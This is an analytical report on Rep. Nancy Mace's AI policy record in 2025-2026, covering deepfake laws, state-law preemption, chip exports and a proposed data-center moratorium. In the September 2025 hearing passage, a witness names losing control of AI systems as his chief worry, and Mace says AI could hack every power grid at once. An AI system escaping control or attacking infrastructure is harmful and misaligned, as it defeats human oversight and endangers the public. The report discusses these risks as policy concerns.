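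The criminal part took effect at once, but platforms had until May 19, 2026 to comply. That month the FTC wrote to at least 15 large companies, opened a complaint website, and warned a dozen more companies that they appeared to be breaking the law (Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026)). Those dozen were "nudify" websites, which risked penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026)). In its letter, the FTC faulted them for giving people no way to request removal. The letter was not a formal finding, and the duty it cited covers the images a site carries, not the making of them. In late September the agency was still explaining to the public how to report platforms that missed the 48-hour deadline.

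In June the Justice Department seized websites that published sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison, the first sentence under the Take It Down Act. But Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that his crimes also involved real images and threats of violence against numerous victims. His sentence therefore gives little indication of the penalty for posting a single fake.

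### An example: one student, one fake nude

Suppose a high school student runs a classmate's photo through a nudify app and posts the result on social media.

| Law | Student who posts it | Platform | Maker of the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 U.S.C. 6851 | Probably not liable, because the image is fake | No removal duty | No duty |
| H.R. 7567 (never enacted) | Up to five years for making or sharing it | Liable only for knowing or reckless distribution | Possibly liable for causing its production |
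| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Up to three years for publishing it to humiliate or harass the classmate, or for sexual gratification | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | No duty unless the maker also runs a covered platform |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act helps the classmate most because it gets the picture off the site without a lawsuit. H.R. 7567 had no removal process, although Mace wanted victims to be able to erase every copy. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not punish the student for making the image and keeping it private, and it does not remove copies from other students' phones.

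Much of Mani's testimony was about the school, which neither the Act nor Mace's bill deals with. Federal law also generally leaves offenders under 18 to the states, so state law would often decide what happened to the student. That is one reason the 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws mattered in such cases.

### Free speech and wrongful removal

The First Amendment objection to the criminal ban is fairly weak. Waldman told the March hearing that the law has long allowed punishment for harmful falsehoods such as defamation and fraud, and that the high courts of Minnesota and Illinois had upheld laws against nonconsensual pornography. The objection is stronger for satire. In November, Connolly had asked about a caricaturist who uses AI to draw a politician as the emperor with no clothes. H.R. 7567 would not have covered an obvious caricature, but it had no exception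 for a realistic one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts images of adults that depict matters of public concern.

The removal rule is more open to abuse. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that these images do serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship." A platform that leaves up an unlawful image risks a large penalty, while the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The platform has only 48 hours to decide, so the safe choice is to delete the image. Waldman's argument doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns images that are in fact unlawful, and a platform may remove an image before any court has looked at it.

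The better reply is that victims can't wait for a court. Mace noted that one Taylor Swift deepfake drew 45 million views before it came down. That justifies fast removal, but Congress could have penalized false requests and let users appeal without slowing removal. Mace's support for the TAKE IT DOWN Act is also hard to reconcile with her opposition to the TikTok bill a year earlier. The Act gives a federal agency some of the power over social media that she had opposed, though only over a much narrower kind of content.

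Laws aimed at the tools have to define which software is illegal. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps but calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad." Mace's approach needs no such definition, but it depends on investigators finding the people who misuse the software. Her Republican colleague Nick Langworthy told the March hearing that more than 99,000 U.S. internet addresses had distributed known child sexual abuse material in three months, and that law enforcement had investigated 782 of them.

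## 2025 to 2026: the race with China, state AI laws and data centers

Mace had less to oppose in Washington after President Trump returned to office. On June 5, 2025, she opened a full Oversight Committee hearing on the government's use of AI by calling his approach a "refreshing reversal" of Biden's. She was "relieved" that the 2023 executive order was gone, according to her prepared remarks in the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Hearing Examining the Federal Government’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She also spoke of the "disastrous impacts" of Biden's policies but didn't name one. Eighteen months earlier, she had said that no one could yet judge the order's impact.

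Most of the remarks continued her older campaign for more AI in government. She said agencies were using it to catch fraud before they paid out money, but that outdated computer systems, slow purchasing and badly managed data held them back. Cutting rules for AI companies does little to fix these problems, because they lie inside the government. She noted that the Trump White House had since told agencies to improve their purchasing, an aim of Biden's order that she had also supported.

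### September 17, 2025: energy, chips and the singularity

Mace said more at the subcommittee's September hearing. In her opening statement, in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), she compared AI to the earlier contests over space and nuclear technology. She said that if the United States led, it would "shape the standards, the ethics, and the economic benefits" of AI, and that if it failed, adversaries who did not share its values would have that influence instead. Eric Schmidt had made much the same argument at her first hearing in 2023. Mace also wanted to develop "potential solutions now before it is too late," a very different position from calling regulation premature, though she didn't say what the solutions were.

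She then asked Samuel Hammond, the economist who had testified in December 2023, about computing and energy. Hammond said a country needs data, talent, computing hardware and energy to compete at the frontier. He said China was level with the United States on talent and possibly ahead on data, because it lacks privacy laws. "They have stolen a bunch of our data, right?" Mace asked. "Of course," Hammond replied, and said it had stolen intellectual property too.

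He said China had added more than 400 gigawatts to its grid in the previous year while the United States had added "approximately zero," since new renewables had only replaced retired coal. The comparison probably exaggerates China's advantage. Hammond later attributed 300 gigawatts of China's growth to renewables, and wind and solar plants produce far less over a year than their rated capacity suggests. But China was clearly building much faster, and Hammond thought only American limits on chip sales kept it from overtaking the United States within years.

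Mace asked whether nuclear power was the answer. Hammond supported it but expected no new reactors before the 2030s. She found this frustrating and said Japan and France had small modular reactors and the U.S. Navy had small reactors in its submarines. "Why are we not using it," she asked, particularly for data centers, so that they could grow as well. These were poor examples, because neither Japan nor France was running a commercial small modular reactor, and a submarine reactor uses highly enriched uranium and doesn't have to produce power at a price customers will pay. Still, the exchange shows that in September 2025 she wanted more data centers and saw power as the obstacle.

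At the same hearing, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, again the Democrats' witness, warned against building data centers too fast in already disadvantaged communities and doubted that the centers would provide many jobs once construction ended. Mace did not pursue either point. Eight months later she was calling for a freeze on construction, but for a different reason.

Mace also returned to her 2023 prediction that AI would soon program AI. She said Elon Musk expected the "singularity" as early as 2026, and asked Hammond to define it. He said it could mean either a point beyond which nobody can predict the future or the moment when AI systems can build their own successors. He considered 2026 an aggressive estimate but expected something like the second within the decade. Mace said people in the technology industry had told her it was 1,000 or 2,000 days away, which would mean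 roughly 2028 to 2031.

When Mace asked what worried him most, Hammond said losing control, either of the systems themselves or of their spread as training costs fell. Mace replied that such systems could "hack every system, every grid everywhere all at the same time," which she called one of her greatest concerns about cybersecurity. Hammond also expected attacks on critical infrastructure, along with smaller ones, such as a student breaking into a school's network.

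To address this danger, Hammond proposed in his opening testimony that the government monitor the abilities of the most advanced models in real time, with early access to new developments, so that officials could prepare. Mace's legal objection to Biden's reporting rule, which had a similar purpose, would not apply to a voluntary program or a new statute. She feared AI that could attack every power grid, but she did not ask Hammond about monitoring, so she left the hearing without a plan for learning in advance which models could do it.

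She asked much more about chips. Hammond had told her Republican colleague Eli Crane that selling China Nvidia's H20 chips could roughly double its data center capacity for running advanced models. In a second round of questions, Mace asked how to "prevent China from getting the chips." Hammond's answers involved three kinds of control:

- **Refusing sales.** The government could decline to approve exports of the chips.
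- **Putting American buyers first.** Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would let U.S. companies buy chips before they went to China.
- **Tracking the hardware.** The Chip Security Act would require chips to have basic location verification, because smugglers were moving them through intermediaries in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan.

Mace asked whether the first bill had a House version, who was sponsoring the second, and whether the government was cracking down on intermediaries in the United States. In her questions she took for granted that China should not have the chips, but she endorsed neither bill. She also said nothing about the administration's role, although Hammond had said it had just approved the H20 sales or was about to. Export controls, unlike Biden's reporting rule, fit easily with her views on China. She did not apply her usual warning about innovation to them, although they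 also restrict American companies.

### State AI laws

Congress had spent part of that summer arguing over who should regulate AI. The state-law moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. It was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. House Republicans put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending package. The House passed the bill in May 2025 by 215 to 214, with one member voting present, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025).

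Mace voted for the "Big Beautiful Bill," as did all but five House Republicans. The Western Journal's *House Passes 'Big Beautiful Bill' by Narrowest of Margins* names the five, and she is not among them. The bill would have failed if one yes vote had switched to no.

That vote is weak evidence of her view of the moratorium, which was a small part of a very large package. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it, after what Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes as heavy media scrutiny and opposition from both parties. Mace voted for the final bill without the moratorium on July 3, as ABC Columbia's *South Carolina lawmakers react as House approves Trump’s sweeping economic package* (2025) shows, so she was evidently willing to support the package either way.

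Mace's September remarks are better evidence. Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, urged Congress to adopt the ten-year pause. Mace asked her why it was so important, and said that "the states' rights thing has to be balanced" but "we do not want to stifle innovation." She then argued that AI is "a Federal issue because it is commerce across state lines," and that a patchwork of state rules makes it hard for companies to operate. Her remarks lean toward preemption, but she did not say she wanted a ten-year pause.

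The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and a law on AI products would probably qualify. But states also regulate many products that cross their borders, and they generally don't have to wait for Congress to act first. The moratorium would have blocked state AI rules before any federal ones existed. Fabrizio answered that the pause would give Congress time to write a national framework, but it didn't guarantee that Congress would write one.

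Fabrizio said that legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and that small companies could not keep up. Turner Lee said that a little over a hundred had become law since January, in 38 states. Companies have to obey only the laws that pass, so the burden was much smaller than Fabrizio's figure implied, although a hundred laws can still be costly for a startup that sells nationwide.

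Mace also said that China, Russia and Iran "do not have any guardrails," and Fabrizio agreed about China. This is wrong about China, which has had binding rules on public generative AI services, including security reviews, since August 2023. The rules serve censorship as well as safety and are no model for the United States, but they are evidence against the idea that China competes without regulating AI.

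Turner Lee replied that the states were experimenting with consumer protection while Congress did nothing. She said state attorneys general were trying to "keep our grandmothers safe from AI," not to compete with China. Mace answered that scams already existed and that she had just received one by email. Turner Lee said that people who need help with scams go to their state attorneys general, not to Congress. Mace said, "Yes. Okay," and moved on.

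Turner Lee made the stronger argument in this exchange, partly because Mace herself had argued in 2024 that new rules should only close gaps in existing law. State legislatures and attorneys general can help find those gaps, and a ten-year ban would have stopped states from fixing many of the ones they found. Mace had also relied that year on a letter in which state attorneys general objected to central control by a federal department. Preemption would place control with Congress instead, but it would still centralize it.

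Congress later declined to pass a similar measure through the annual defense bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against "the most onerous and excessive laws emerging from the States," as Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported. In it, he called for a national framework and promised action in the meantime. The order is a fair test of Mace's complaint that Biden had made AI policy without Congress, since Congress had twice considered overriding state AI laws and declined. Her known remarks on preemption predate the order.

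### "Data centers pay their own way"

In 2026 Mace ran for governor of South Carolina and began to talk about data centers as a cost to households. WFAE (2026) reported that at a debate on April 1, she said residents should not pay "a single dime" of the energy costs of data centers coming into the state. A week later she promised a law modeled on a Florida bill. Folks (2026) wrote that the bill would make data centers pay their own utility costs and give local governments more control over development. Mace also wanted data centers to pay for grid upgrades, with "zero cost-shifting to residential customers or small businesses."

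A utility that builds power plants and lines for a new data center normally recovers the money through the rates it charges customers. If the data center's rate is too low, or if it closes early or uses less power than promised, other customers may have to cover the difference. A long-term contract reduces that risk. In a February poll by the S.C. Policy Council that Folks cites, 76 percent of respondents wanted to require such contracts, and only 8 percent thought data centers should get power on the same terms as other large customers.

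On May 18, three weeks before the primary, Mace went further and proposed a one-year moratorium on building new data centers in the state. "South Carolina is not Big Tech's personal power grid," she said in *Rep. Nancy Mace Calls For One-Year Moratorium On New Data Centers* (Office of Rep. Nancy Mace, 2026). The pause would give lawmakers time to make data centers pay for their energy and any grid upgrades they needed. After that, "data centers pay their own way or they do not come here." She also wanted to avoid eminent domain, the power to take private land for public use in return for payment, which she said was being used in Georgia.

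Twenty-one state representatives had already sponsored a moratorium resolution in February, according to the South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 5286* (2026), but it had not advanced beyond the Ways and Means Committee. As a member of Congress, Mace could not impose a pause herself.

Her statement gave no figure for how much data centers had added to electricity bills in South Carolina. MeriTalk's *Mace Calls for a Statewide Pause on New Data Centers* cites a Bloomberg finding that electricity costs near data centers had risen by as much as 267 percent in five years, but that is the extreme case and does not show what happened in South Carolina. The state had about 44 data centers, against 398 in Virginia, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nancy Mace calls for data center construction freeze in South Carolina* (2026). The worry about future demand has better support from an Energy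 Department report, cited by the Examiner, that put data centers at 4.4 percent of the country's electricity use in 2023 and projected 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028.

Even if the costs are real, lawmakers could make data centers pay them without stopping construction. The best argument for a pause is that developers might otherwise rush to sign cheap contracts before the new rules took effect, but Mace did not make that argument. Her rule on costs also would not settle the eminent domain problem, since a company can pay its whole power bill and still benefit when a utility takes a farmer's land for a power line.

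### Objections in the governor's race

Mace was the only candidate at a late May debate who backed the moratorium. Bustos reported in *'You're a fraud, too'* that businessman Rom Reddy wanted no data centers at all, while Representative Ralph Norman and Attorney General Alan Wilson opposed a pause.

Norman objected that government should not stop a business from building, and cited private property rights. He would have left decisions to cities and counties and given data centers no special incentives. His objection was awkward for Mace, who had called herself a "free-market girl" earlier in the debate when she criticized the state's ban on direct car sales. Making a company pay the full cost of its power is compatible with a free market, but forbidding it to build at its own expense is much harder to reconcile with one. Mace replied that she would "always choose people over power" and warned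 again about eminent domain. With that warning she answered Norman's point about property, because landowners who lose their farms also have property rights.

Wilson's objection was closer to what Mace had said in September 2025. He agreed with Trump that data centers are a national security issue and said "they're going somewhere, whether it's China or other states." Mace had told her subcommittee that the country was in a race for AI leadership, and wanted reactors so that data centers could grow. She did not mention China in her moratorium statement.

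A pause in one small state would probably push projects to Georgia or Texas rather than China, so Wilson's argument is weak against Mace's plan alone, but it gets stronger if many states do the same. Long and Miller (2026), in *Nancy Mace pushes for statewide data center moratorium*, counted similar measures in at least 12 other states, though most had stalled or met opposition, and Maine's governor had vetoed the one closest to becoming law. They also reported that Mace had no immediate plans to support a nationwide freeze, which limits the conflict with her views on China. She could want the country to build data centers quickly and still want South Carolina to wait, though other states would then bear the burdens of a race she considers vital to all of them.

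Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a national data center freeze in March, to last until safety measures were in place, and Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the "existential harm" AI posed to society. Mace instead asked who would pay for the power and whose land developers would get. She had changed her mind about how fast data centers should grow, at least in her own state, but she was not asking for regulation of AI itself, and her proposal put no conditions on the models that companies train or run in the centers.

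Her proposal can also be reconciled with her September remarks on state law. AI companies sell the same model everywhere, so she could oppose a patchwork of state rules on models and still want South Carolina to set its own terms for data centers, which use land and electricity that states have long regulated.

Other critics thought the moratorium unnecessary. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) argued that fear was driving the state's debate. Danny Black, who leads a regional development group, had said in March that data centers brought large benefits and that "the welcome mat is still out," MeriTalk reported. Jenn Pellegrino, in the FITSNews opinion piece *A Palmetto Proving Ground for Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), warned against giving up the state's "economic momentum." She favored Trump's agreement with large technology companies, which promised to pay for the electricity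 and infrastructure their data centers need. Mace wanted nearly the same thing, but the pledge is voluntary, and a utility commission can't enforce a company's promise to the White House. A state law would be firmer, and lawmakers could pass one without a moratorium.

### After the primary

Mace lost the Republican primary for governor on June 9, finishing fifth and failing to carry her own county or congressional district, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nancy Mace’s thrashing in South Carolina governor’s race caps a rough downfall* (2026). Wilson and Lieutenant Governor Pamela Evette, whom Trump had endorsed, advanced to a runoff, CBS News' *Rep. Nancy Mace fails to advance in GOP primary* reported. The result is poor evidence of what voters thought about data centers, since her position on who should pay was popular and many other factors affected the race.

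She had also attacked the legislature's attempt at reform. She told Republicans in Greenville that one data center bill, whose number she could not remember, would leave residents "on the hook" for energy and water costs despite its promise to protect them, according to an automated transcript in PolitiQuote's *Nancy Mace*. She criticized a Senate bill on similar grounds in a podcast interview with Knapp, *Gubernatorial candidate Nancy Mace ready to take on data centers*, and promised to write a better one.

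On July 10, a month after her defeat, Mace repeated her call for a moratorium. CNBC had just ranked South Carolina among the ten states best placed to win AI data center deals. She said the state needed a year to understand the effects on its grid and on its water supply, which her May statement had not mentioned (Office of Rep. Nancy Mace, *Rep. Nancy Mace Renews Call for One-Year Moratorium*, 2026). Since she no longer had a primary to win, this suggests that the proposal was not only a campaign device, although she risked little by repeating it.

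Governor Henry McMaster declined in September to call for a statewide moratorium on data centers (Schechter, 2026, *Gov. McMaster declines calling for SC-wide data center moratorium*). But 13 counties had passed their own moratoriums between January and October 2, six of them in September (OToole, 2026, *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail*). Norman and Wilson had argued for leaving the choice to local communities.
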